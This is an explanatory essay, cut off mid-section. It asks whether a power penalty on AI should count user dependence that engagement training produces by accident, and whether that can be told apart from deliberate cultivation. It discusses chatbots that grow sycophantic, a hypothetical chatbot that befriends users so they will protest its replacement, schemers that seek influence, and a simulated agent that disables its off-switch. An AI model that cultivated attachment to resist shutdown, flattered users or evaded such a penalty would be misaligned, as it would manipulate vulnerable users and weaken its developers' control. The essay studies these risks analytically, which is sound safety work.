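# User dependence that training selects for: should a penalty on AI power count it, and can it be told from deliberate cultivation?

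## What unplanned dependence is and why it matters for a power penalty

A power penalty is a proposed safety measure that adds a term to an AI system's objective, lowering the system's score as its ability to achieve goals in general grows. Users who depend on a chatbot can add to that ability, because they may do what it suggests or object when its developer tries to withdraw it. Training on users' approval can produce such dependence even if the chatbot has no plan to exploit it. It is an open question whether a penalty should count this unplanned dependence.

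Suppose two chatbots each write to a lonely man, "I'm always glad when you come back." The habitual chatbot writes this because similar sentences scored well in training, and it has no representation of any use for the man's attachment. The planning chatbot writes it because it expects its developer to replace it next year and will need an ally who protests. The man reads the same words either way, so he has no reason to grow attached more slowly to one chatbot than to the other.

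### How a chatbot learns from its users

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, developers prompt the model, rate its replies with reward signals, and update it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Over many rounds the model acquires habits, which doesn't require it to represent the signal or have high ratings as a goal. People cannot rate every reply, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the human signal, and use its score instead.

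The signal can be almost anything a user does. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's chatbot, lists thumbs up and down, the sentiment of the user's next message, whether the user carries on the conversation, and whether the user comes back the next day. Thumbs and heart reactions are approval signals, which record whether someone liked a reply. Staying and returning are retention signals, and a person can return out of need as well as liking. The two kinds of signal were linked in Meta's data, where a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That link was one reason Han and colleagues trained on hearts, since retention itself can be much harder to model.

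Developers also use these signals to choose between finished models. In an A/B test, they give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what the users do; OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. "Engagement optimization" means training or selecting a model by how much people approve of it, keep talking to it or come back to it.

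Such training can produce quite mindless habits. When Han and colleagues trained their model too heavily to earn heart reactions, it began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts at the end of a chat, so affectionate goodbyes scored well, which is enough to explain the habit. A more serious habit is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant.

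### Dependence and ordinary reliance

A person depends on a system if they cannot readily do without it, or if losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never used it. A bookkeeper who uses a calculator but can still add by hand merely relies on it. If the battery dies, she works more slowly. A bookkeeper who can no longer add by hand depends on the calculator, because without it she is worse off than if she had never used one.

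A user can meet one half of the definition without the other. A housebound man whose only company is a chatbot cannot readily do without it, yet if the service closed, he would be no worse off than if he had never signed up. That comparison with never having used the chatbot matters most for judging whether it harmed him. How much he would lose now matters more for judging the chatbot's power, because it determines what he would do to keep it.

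Dependence is not always harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This person depends on GPS, but the researchers do not call them disempowered. They reserve that word for people whose beliefs have become inaccurate or whose judgments and actions have drifted from their own values. Their scale for "reliance and dependency" starts with users who treat the AI as one tool among many, then moves to habitual checking, distress when the AI is unavailable, and finally being unable to function without it.

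Overreliance is harder to define for emotional support than for decision aids. Researchers who study decision aids count it as overreliance when a user accepts a wrong output, which is a fairly clear threshold. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that comfort has no equivalent of a wrong output. They regard turning to an AI for comfort as unproblematic in itself, and call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They record any harm that follows separately.

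Current measures of AI dependence do not yet capture these distinctions well, which makes it hard to put a number for dependence into a penalty. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that these measures did not match participants' own reports of dependence. How often people turned to a chatbot, and how their behavior changed over time, seemed more informative than session length.

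### Habit and intent

Selected-for dependence is user dependence caused by habits that training reinforced because they scored well, with no plan in the model to use that dependence. Cultivated influence is dependence, loyalty or trust that a system builds in order to use it later. Only cultivated influence involves strategic intent, which means choosing an action because of the future influence it is expected to bring.

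On a loose reading of "intent", even the habitual chatbot has it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. If training rewarded a system for an outcome, the system might count as wanting it, and its strengthened tendency to act might count as a belief that the act works, though the paper acknowledges that this may stretch "belief" too far.

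Even on the loose reading, a habitual chatbot that training rewarded for return visits intends the man's return but does not intend to have an ally. The same paper quotes another test, by which an agent intends an effect if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. If the man comes back every night but shrugs when the developer retires the model, the planning chatbot's sentence has failed by this test, while the habitual chatbot's has not.

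*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for its decision, and shows how to use that definition to infer language models' intentions from their behavior. On an account of this kind, we would check what the choice depends on. If the warm sentence could bring no future influence, the planning chatbot would have no reason to write it, but the habitual chatbot would still write it.

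The same training could plausibly produce either the habitual chatbot or the planning one. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several kinds of motivation that would lead to the same behavior in training. A kludge is a patchwork of stand-ins for whatever scored well, such as saying sycophantic things. A fitness-seeker pursues whatever gets its own way of behaving reinforced, such as reward. A schemer seeks influence as a means to some further goal. The habitual chatbot is a kludge, and the planning chatbot is a schemer. A fitness-seeker fits neither description well, because it might write the warm sentence on purpose, but only to get a high score.

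A system's apparent sincerity does not rule out exploitation either. *Persona parasitology*, an essay on the characters that chatbots adopt, argues that a persona can sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that selection favors because it exploits users. Some commenters doubted that anything like Darwinian evolution is at work in chatbots, but the argument still holds because training also selects behavior.

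### What a power penalty does

In its general form the penalty is a subtraction:

*score = task reward − λ × power*

Power here means roughly the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, which is how *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines it for people. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty grows with each unit of power. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave an early formula of this form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, but it penalized a system's impact on the world instead of its power. They wanted an upper limit on the task reward and none on the penalty, so that a large success could not offset a large penalty.

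The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) penalized an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, relative to doing nothing. In some of his small simulated worlds, low values of λ allowed damaging side effects. With λ above 1, the agent never completed its task.

In a made-up case, a warm reply earns a task reward of 1.0 and adds 0.5 units of power, while a plainer reply earns 0.8 and adds 0.1. The warm reply scores higher when the penalty weight λ is 0.25 (0.875 to 0.775), but the plainer reply scores higher when λ is 1 (0.7 to 0.5). The calculation doesn't include the chatbot's reason for writing the reply. If developers apply the penalty during training, it can therefore weaken a habit as well as a plan, because lower-scoring replies become rarer in either case. But someone must first decide whether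 to count the man's attachment in the 0.5 units of power.

### Why dependent people might count

The argument for counting unplanned dependence is that dependent people may act for a system or defend it. There is suggestive evidence that they act for it. Anthropic, summarizing the study by Sharma and colleagues, describes users who sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and sometimes regretted it immediately. Those users had asked for the drafts, and Anthropic's reading is that they ceded their judgment and Claude obliged, without pushing them in any direction. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, based on one person's review of hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes users who published manifestos, founded online communities and campaigned for AI rights on behalf of chatbot personas. They often did so at what looked like the persona's prompting, though the essay notes that parasites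 in nature seldom intend anything. The review covered accounts that stood out, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

The evidence on defending is firmer. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 posts from nine days of the campaign. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai found that anger at losing the choice of model was a major reason private grievances became a collective protest, so the campaign reflects more than dependence. The campaign was organized, though. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*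 (2026) classed 6,262 posts, nearly 11% of those it could code, as concerned with collective action.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. The campaign had only limited success, as OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end API access to GPT-4o that February. None of these studies offers evidence that GPT-4o sought the protest.

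A developer trying to withdraw a model faces the same petition whether or not the model planned for one. But a planning chatbot could choose whom to befriend and tell them when to protest, while the influence of a chatbot that fosters dependence out of habit has an effect only if circumstances happen to trigger it. It is debatable whether an ability that nothing in the system would ever use counts as power. Turner opens his thesis with two imagined futures that bear on this question. In one, thousands of narrow systems compete for human attention and nobody can remove them; in the other, intelligent agents take power to pursue goals they picked up in training. He thinks neither is likely in its details, but he ends both with the same sentence, that humanity has lost control of the future.

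The case of the lonely man and his chatbot raises two questions. Should a power penalty be as large for a chatbot that fosters his attachment out of habit as for one that plans to? And could anyone tell which kind he is talking to?

Few authors have framed the question this way, and the three main answers are partly reconstructed from work on related problems. The first is that the penalty should count dependence whatever produced it, because the hold on people is the same. The second is that it should count only influence that the system aims at. The third is that the remedy lies outside the penalty, in correcting the training objective that rewarded the habit and holding the developer responsible for the result.

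## How training on approval and retention comes to favor reliance

All three views assume that training on users' reactions can favor habits in a chatbot that make people rely on it. Two papers from Meta describe such training in enough detail to trace how a single click helps change the model. They explain how a chatbot gains more approval and use, but neither measured dependence, so they don't show how many users become unable to do without it.

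### From a heart to a changed model

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of its messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it was linked with retention more strongly than thumbs-up was. A ten-point rise in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds of staying, compared with 8% for hearts. These are correlations, and contented users may be more likely both to react positively and to stay.

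The team then built a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. They gathered a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of history and a label for whether the user had given it a heart. They oversampled the replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone and style.

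The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. A heart that one user gives a sentence therefore makes similar sentences more likely in everyone else's conversations.

Besides the reward for hearts, training used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live test, each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

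| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The 28% is a relative gain, from roughly 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. When the researchers read the replies, the most visible change was a more "bubbly" tone, with more cheer and exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are presumably also the uses in which people are most likely to grow attached.

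### Why the goodbyes suggest a habit and not a plan

People tend to give hearts as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message in the training data to have one. The data didn't show whether users gave the heart because of the goodbye or only because they were leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot with the heaviest weight on hearts answered each message with a farewell. Both heart-trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

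The model learned to end conversations. A system whose goal was to keep a user around for some later purpose would be unlikely to keep doing that, and even one whose goal was to collect as many hearts as possible would do better to keep him talking.

The result is evidence against a plan that extends beyond the current reply, which cultivated influence requires. It doesn't rule out every aim. A fitness-seeker that sought only a high score for its current reply would also say goodbye, because doing so raises that score.

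The goodbyes also suggest that training on approval does not always drive people to use a product more. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a proxy for lasting satisfaction, and the resulting chatbot cut chats short. Their live test measured hearts but not return visits, so it is unclear whether the change kept more users or fewer. Some of the farewells included an invitation, such as "I'll be here if you need anything", so the habit could shorten a conversation and still encourage the user to come back.

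### Selecting for a week of use

Meta's other project went after continued use more directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement, which the team split into breadth and depth:

*breadth = the share of days on which a user engages, averaged over everyone in the group*

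*depth = total engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at all*

In an invented group of four users over seven days, one chats every day and sends 70 messages in all, another chats on one day and sends 10, and two never open the app. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 1/7, 0 and 0, or about 29%. Depth is 80 messages divided by two active users, or 40. If the daily user doubles her messages to 140, depth rises to 75 and breadth stays the same. A rise in depth can therefore come from a few heavy users, who matter most to concerns about dependence, or from a modest increase in everyone's messages.

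Nobody can train a model directly on these numbers, because a week of behavior doesn't show which word in which reply should change. The team instead relied mainly on a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. They also built predictors of user behavior, including one that estimated whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

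The team used its predictors of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help choose which sample replies the model would learn from. It kept them out of the reinforcement learning reward because they were too easy to game. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor rewarded flattery. It also favored long answers over clarifying questions, because people tended not to rate replies until they had a final answer. Two teams at Meta thus found much the same bias toward pleasant endings.

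The team trained the model one reply at a time. They took an unfinished conversation, had the model write the next message, and adjusted the model according to that message's score. They did not simulate the rest of the conversation.

They then tested each new version against the current one for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Relative to the version in use at the time, the largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, from version 14, and the largest gain in depth was 19.4%, from version 13. Version 13 raised breadth by only 2.1%.

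Version 12 failed, with breadth barely changing and depth falling by 2.9% in the live test. The reward model had scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, an unusually high win rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model to a point where the reward model's scores no longer tracked what people liked, and they decided to keep such win rates below 65% in future. That limit is a rough guide at best, because version 14 reached 68.1% by the same measure and had the best breadth result of all.

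### The inner loop and the outer loop

The *CharacterFlywheel* project has two nested selection loops. In the inner loop, training compares possible replies and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the outer loop, the developer compares versions of the model and decides which to ship.

The outer loop measures later effects than the inner loop does. The inner loop rewards a reply for an annotator's preference or, at most, for a predicted response within ten minutes. If a reply leads a lonely man to open the app again days later, the inner loop doesn't reward it for that. The outer loop counts the return visit but credits it to the model as a whole. A habit that brings people back can therefore survive and spread because the model versions that have it win their tests, even though no individual reply was ever rewarded for a return visit.

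A two-way test selects one of two models but gives little evidence about which of their many differences mattered. Some of Meta's gains had nothing to do with conversational habits. Letting users request images, for instance, raised breadth by 1.7%. The model also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests over the later versions. People may have used the characters more because the characters had improved.

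The loops also feed each other, because once a version ships, its conversations supply the prompts for the next round of training. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from older versions. They also kept long-running conversations in the mix, partly for "power user retention".

An experiment with emojis suggests how a style can grow through this feedback. The team removed all emojis from the text the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to chatbots imitating the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and says training can amplify this imitation. Warm or clinging phrases might spread the same way, though nobody in this project tested that.

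The version 12 episode shows that the outer loop can correct a version that people use less, because the live test detects the drop in use. Had version 12 made people use the product more because they could no longer manage without it, the increase would have counted as a success in the same test.

For the same reason, none of these results measures dependence. Han and colleagues counted hearts, and Nie and colleagues counted active days and messages. Neither team reports asking users how they would cope if the chatbot disappeared. Their control groups could not show whether users were worse off than if they had never started, because people in those groups also used a version of the chatbot. Seven days is also a short time for users to lose skills or friendships.

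### How a small advantage compounds

A toy example with invented numbers shows how small an advantage a habit needs for training to favor it. Suppose a chatbot has two styles of reply. One invites the user to come back ("Tell me tomorrow how it went") and the other simply answers. Users approve of the inviting style 12% of the time and of the plain style 10% of the time. At the start, 10% of replies use the inviting style.

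Now let each round of training multiply the frequency of each style in proportion to its approval. The odds of the inviting style, meaning its share divided by the plain style's share, then grow by a factor of 12/10, or 1.2, every round:

*odds after n rounds = (0.10 / 0.90) × 1.2ⁿ*

The inviting style makes up about 12% of replies after one round, 22% after five, 41% after 10 and 81% after 20. Meanwhile, the chatbot's overall approval rate rises from 10.2% to 11.6%. A developer watching that rate would see a slow, welcome improvement and might not notice that the typical reply now asks the user to return.

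The calculation doesn't include what the chatbot wants or expects, or whether users become dependent. If the invitations do make some people reliant, that is a side effect of a two-point difference in approval. The two points are made up, but the direction is plausible. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges highly, and in some experiments training on feedback has even produced manipulation.

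The same arithmetic can also make the style rarer. Suppose the inviting style makes replies slightly less helpful, and the reward for helpfulness outweighs the gain in approval, so that the odds of the style are multiplied by 0.95 each round. After 20 rounds, the style falls from 10% of replies to about 4%. The balance between rewards determines whether a habit spreads or fades, and a small shift in that balance can reverse the trend.

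This calculation simplifies real training. Multiplying each style by its relative success is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the same equation to analyze reward-driven training, but treats it as an idealization rather than a literal description of standard training updates. Developers also commonly add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, as both Meta teams did, and this slows or stops the drift.

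A more general result does not depend on the toy's assumptions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for how much any trait of a model's replies changes in one training step. For traits that can be read off the text, it is:

*change in the trait's average level = covariance(growth factor of a reply, trait score of that reply)*

The growth factor is the reply's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when replies with the trait tend to gain probability. This is a form of the Price equation, also from evolutionary biology. In the first round of the toy example it gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.102, or about 1.8 percentage points, which matches the rise from 10% to nearly 12%. The product 0.1 × 0.9, the share of inviting replies times the share of plain ones, is small when either style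 is rare, so the habit starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If no reply shows the trait, the product is zero and the trait can't spread.

Under the formula, a trait that correlates with reward can spread even if it causes none of that reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected foxes purely for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and spotted coats. Similarly, an invitation to return might add nothing to a reply's approval, but if it tends to appear in kinder replies and users approve of kindness, it will become more common too.

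Their main experiment was about sycophancy. They trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt also included an answer suggested by "another person", and they varied how often the suggestion was right. They then tested whether the trained model would follow wrong suggestions. When the suggestions in training had been right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training. When they had been right at least half the time, five of the nine training runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. The formula accounted closely for the change.

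This experiment is weaker evidence for pure hitchhiking than the foxes are, because training did reward deference indirectly. Following a suggestion that is usually right is an easy way to get correct answers. Runs with the same settings but different random starts also produced models that differed considerably in how much they deferred, so the same training recipe may produce a deferential model one time and an independent one the next.

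The formula can attribute a change to selection after it has happened, but cannot by itself predict where a long training run will end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make particular traits more common. Developers could in principle use such tools to track a reliance-inviting style throughout training. To reduce an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward. This has the same form as a power penalty, but penalizes a trait instead of power.

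### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 both loops failed at once in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of such behavior.

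OpenAI had changed the inner loop by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the terms of the toy example, flattery may have started to become more likely each round instead of less likely. OpenAI did not claim that thumbs data alone caused the problem, though it noted that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

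The result then passed the outer loop. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process. OpenAI chose to launch despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

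By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unsatisfactory, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The metrics did not show the problem because the training reward and the launch test both drew on users' approval, and a flattered user may well press thumbs-up. Since the test relied on the same kind of signal as the reward, it added little protection. The only evidence from another source was the testers' unease.

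OpenAI's account shows that approval data can help push a widely used chatbot toward a habit its developer did not want, and that a standard A/B test can fail to stop it. But the company was explaining its own mistake, and the account doesn't include the underlying data, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The account also doesn't show that anyone became dependent in the few days before the rollback.

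OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over worrying behavior even when A/B results looked good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That could help, since people may come to resent flattery they enjoyed at first, but much depends on how a developer measures long-term satisfaction. Measuring whether people still use the product months later would not distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones.

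### Developers' practice in 2026

These accounts are somewhat old. Meta published the *CharacterFlywheel* paper in March 2026, but the last version it tested dates from March 2025. OpenAI's promises from spring 2025 are weak evidence of what it does at the end of 2026. The accounts don't show whether any large developer now trains a chatbot directly on return visits, but both Meta teams expressed interest in moving that way. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they would like to explore, and Nie and colleagues encourage more research on using behavioral signals in reinforcement learning.

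Recommendation systems, which choose the posts or pictures a user sees, are a more recent parallel. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a method that the image-sharing site Pinterest already uses for its home feed, search and notifications. Return visits are rare, come late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation, so the researchers looked for behavior within a single session that predicts whether a user will return.

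Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and compared the roughly 4% who became active on three or more days in each of the following two weeks with the rest. People who saved images or followed a chain of related ones, which the team calls a "rabbit hole", were more likely to become active. Light browsing across many topics was associated with a lower chance of this, after adjusting for how much people had seen. Longer sessions were also associated with a faster return, although the team notes that this link is observational. They then rewarded the recommender for the behavior associated with becoming more active, and live tests showed gains in engagement and retention.

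The method gives a single recommendation credit for what the user does later in the session, and so indirectly for the likelihood of a return visit. If a chatbot developer adopted it, the inner loop would take into account the chance that the lonely man returns on Thursday. A sentence that tends to precede his return could be rewarded as soon as the chatbot wrote it, so training could favor the habit before any seven-day test.

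## First view: penalize dependence whatever produced it

On the first view, a power penalty should count the lonely man's attachment in full, whether the chatbot produced it by habit or by plan. A man who inherits a fortune can buy as much with it as a man who schemed for it. Similarly, a chatbot's ability to influence people depends on how attached they are, not on how they became attached. Sociologists have long thought of power this way, and two formal proposals for safer AI suggest the same view.

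### Power as a capacity

The simplest statement of the idea is more than sixty years old. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, equated one party's power over another with the other's dependence:

*power of A over B = dependence of B on A*

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about what A provides, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. A lonely man who badly wants company and can find it only in a chatbot is highly dependent on both counts. He can be dependent without realizing it, because Emerson included rewards that people obtain unconsciously.

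The equation does not include A's intentions, and in one of Emerson's examples the power arises by accident. A young woman badly wants to date, and a young man takes her out now and then while seeing other women too. He has the advantage without having done anything to make her dependent, and at some point he "discovers" it and begins to make demands. Emerson thought that such unequal relationships encourage the stronger party to use its power. A chatbot that makes people dependent out of habit is like the young man before he discovers his advantage.

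Emerson also thought that power over someone can extend beyond the need that gave rise to it. He wrote that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might follow that person into crime. By the same reasoning, a man who depends on a chatbot for company might do things for it that have nothing to do with company.

Emerson's theory covers people and groups, so applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation. It also fits a power penalty imperfectly, because Emerson held that power belongs to a relationship and doubted that "generalized power", detached from particular relationships, means anything. A penalty requires a single number for the whole system, so its designer would have to decide how much each of thousands of relationships matters and add them up.

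Other theorists agree that power can exist without being used. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, measured a person's power by the most influence he could exert, even if he often chose to exert less. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, the sociologist Steven Lukes argues that people can have power they never exercise, and that power can also have effects they do not intend. His main reason is that we often hold people responsible for results they neither intended nor acted to bring about. City officials who could relieve a housing shortage have power over poor tenants even if they have never noticed the problem.

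Lukes takes up the philosopher Peter Morriss's question of why we need a concept of power at all. One purpose is practical, to know who can affect us, and another is moral, to know whom to blame. Intent matters a great deal for blame, but a power penalty mainly serves the practical purpose. A designer can therefore consider the habitual chatbot blameless and still count its power, without first settling which formal definition of intent fits a language model.

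An AI can have power in this sense and still have good aims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a well-known set of theorems that define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and points out that an agent could seek that ability out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. The paper uses this point to criticize arguments that move too quickly from power-seeking to catastrophe. For the same reason, even a penalty that measures a chatbot's power correctly does not show how much harm to expect.

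### Losing influence without an adversary

The first view gains support from an argument that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and people have less to bargain with. In Emerson's terms, people lose power over institutions that no longer depend on them.

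Kulveit and colleagues discuss several roles for AI, including companionship. Few people have friends with unlimited patience and affection, and AI can supply both cheaply. The researchers also expect AI to get better at finding psychological weaknesses, much as A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive. Both developments can happen because they sell, without any AI system aiming to make users dependent.

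Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than before, but have a shrinking say in where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or can no longer understand and take part in the culture around them. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice. A user who gets better advice every year may feel more capable while the systems advising him gain influence much faster.

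Sharma and colleagues suggest a step between today's chatbots and this scenario. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people on those teams have ceded their judgment to the AI, but the teams still outperform people working alone, a growing amount of important work could drift away from human values.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models this process for a single user, whose dependence on an AI adviser changes as the advice goes on. The adviser faces a trade-off between answering well and cultivating dependence. The paper compares this to markets where switching is costly for customers, so a firm can invest in winning them and profit from them later.

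Kulveit and colleagues are arguing about a possible future, not reporting a measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People might interrupt that progress. The #Keep4o campaign shows that chatbot users can organize quickly, though their goal was to keep a model, not to restrain one.

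Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole societies, and a penalty in one chatbot's objective would do little about an economy that no longer needs workers. But if they are even partly right, a penalty that counted only deliberate influence would miss a large part of the danger.

### What a system could do and what it would do

To apply the first view, a designer needs a way to measure ability separately from intent. The best-known formula of this kind is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They compare what an agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing for one step:

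*penalty(action) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|*

*score = task reward − λ × penalty / scale*

Each Qᵢ belongs to a different test goal, which need not be anything the agent wants. Qᵢ(action) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as effectively as possible. The sum adds up the changes across all the test goals. It is divided by the scale, the total of the Qᵢ(nothing) values, so that the choice of units doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues generated the test goals at random, and in simple simulated worlds as few as five were enough to steer the agent away from damaging side effects.

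Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and each would grant an unusual request, such as writing to the developer in protest, with probability 0.05. If the chatbot asked them all, about 50 would comply. Now suppose its warm habits make 200 of them dependent, and those 200 would grant the request with probability 0.5. The number who would comply rises to:

*800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.5 = 40 + 100 = 140*

If the test goal is to get as many people as possible to comply, and we treat the whole run of warm replies as one action, the penalty is 140 − 50 = 90. Dividing by the scale of 50 gives 1.8, so with a λ of 0.1 the chatbot loses 0.18 points, even if it never asks anyone for anything. A planning chatbot that made the same 200 people dependent would lose the same amount.

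A designer could instead measure what the chatbot would actually do. If it never makes the request, nobody can comply, so the measure is zero both before and after the 200 users become dependent. This is appealing because a request does no harm if the chatbot never makes it.

But a chatbot's behavior can change much faster than its users' attachment. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions overnight. New instructions, more training or an intruder could cause a chatbot with unused influence over 140 people to start making requests of them, and they would be just as dependent as they were the day before. A developer's forecast of what a model would do also relies on tests, which cover only the situations someone thought to try.

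One drawback of measuring what a system could do is that the measure counts a lot of influence nobody will ever use, since any popular service could sway a great many people if it tried. The example also assumes that dependence makes people ten times as likely to comply, which is an invented figure. Users devoted to a chatbot may still ignore a strange request from it.

The formula also has trouble with effects that build up slowly, as Turner and colleagues found in a test with an off-switch. Their simulated agent would shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps, and a version that looked only one step ahead disabled it. If the agent did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so waiting and disabling the switch immediately looked almost equally good for its future abilities. In the worked example that explains this failure, disabling the switch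 incurs a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor, or 250 at the value they used, 0.996.

A chatbot poses the same problem. If it writes the lonely man a plain reply tonight, it can still write a clinging one tomorrow, so the two replies look almost the same in a one-step comparison. In their experiments, the researchers dealt with this problem by simulating both options nine steps ahead and comparing the results there. For dependence that grows over months, this would mean predicting a user's attachment months in advance.

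The formula also counts change in either direction, so it would penalize even a chatbot that helped the 200 users regain their independence. Turner and colleagues had a good reason to count increases in ability as well as decreases. If only decreases counted, an agent could avoid shutdown without penalty, because staying on leaves it with more abilities than being off. Counting only increases would still penalize avoiding shutdown, but wouldn't discourage a chatbot from weaning people off itself.

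### Measuring people's power instead

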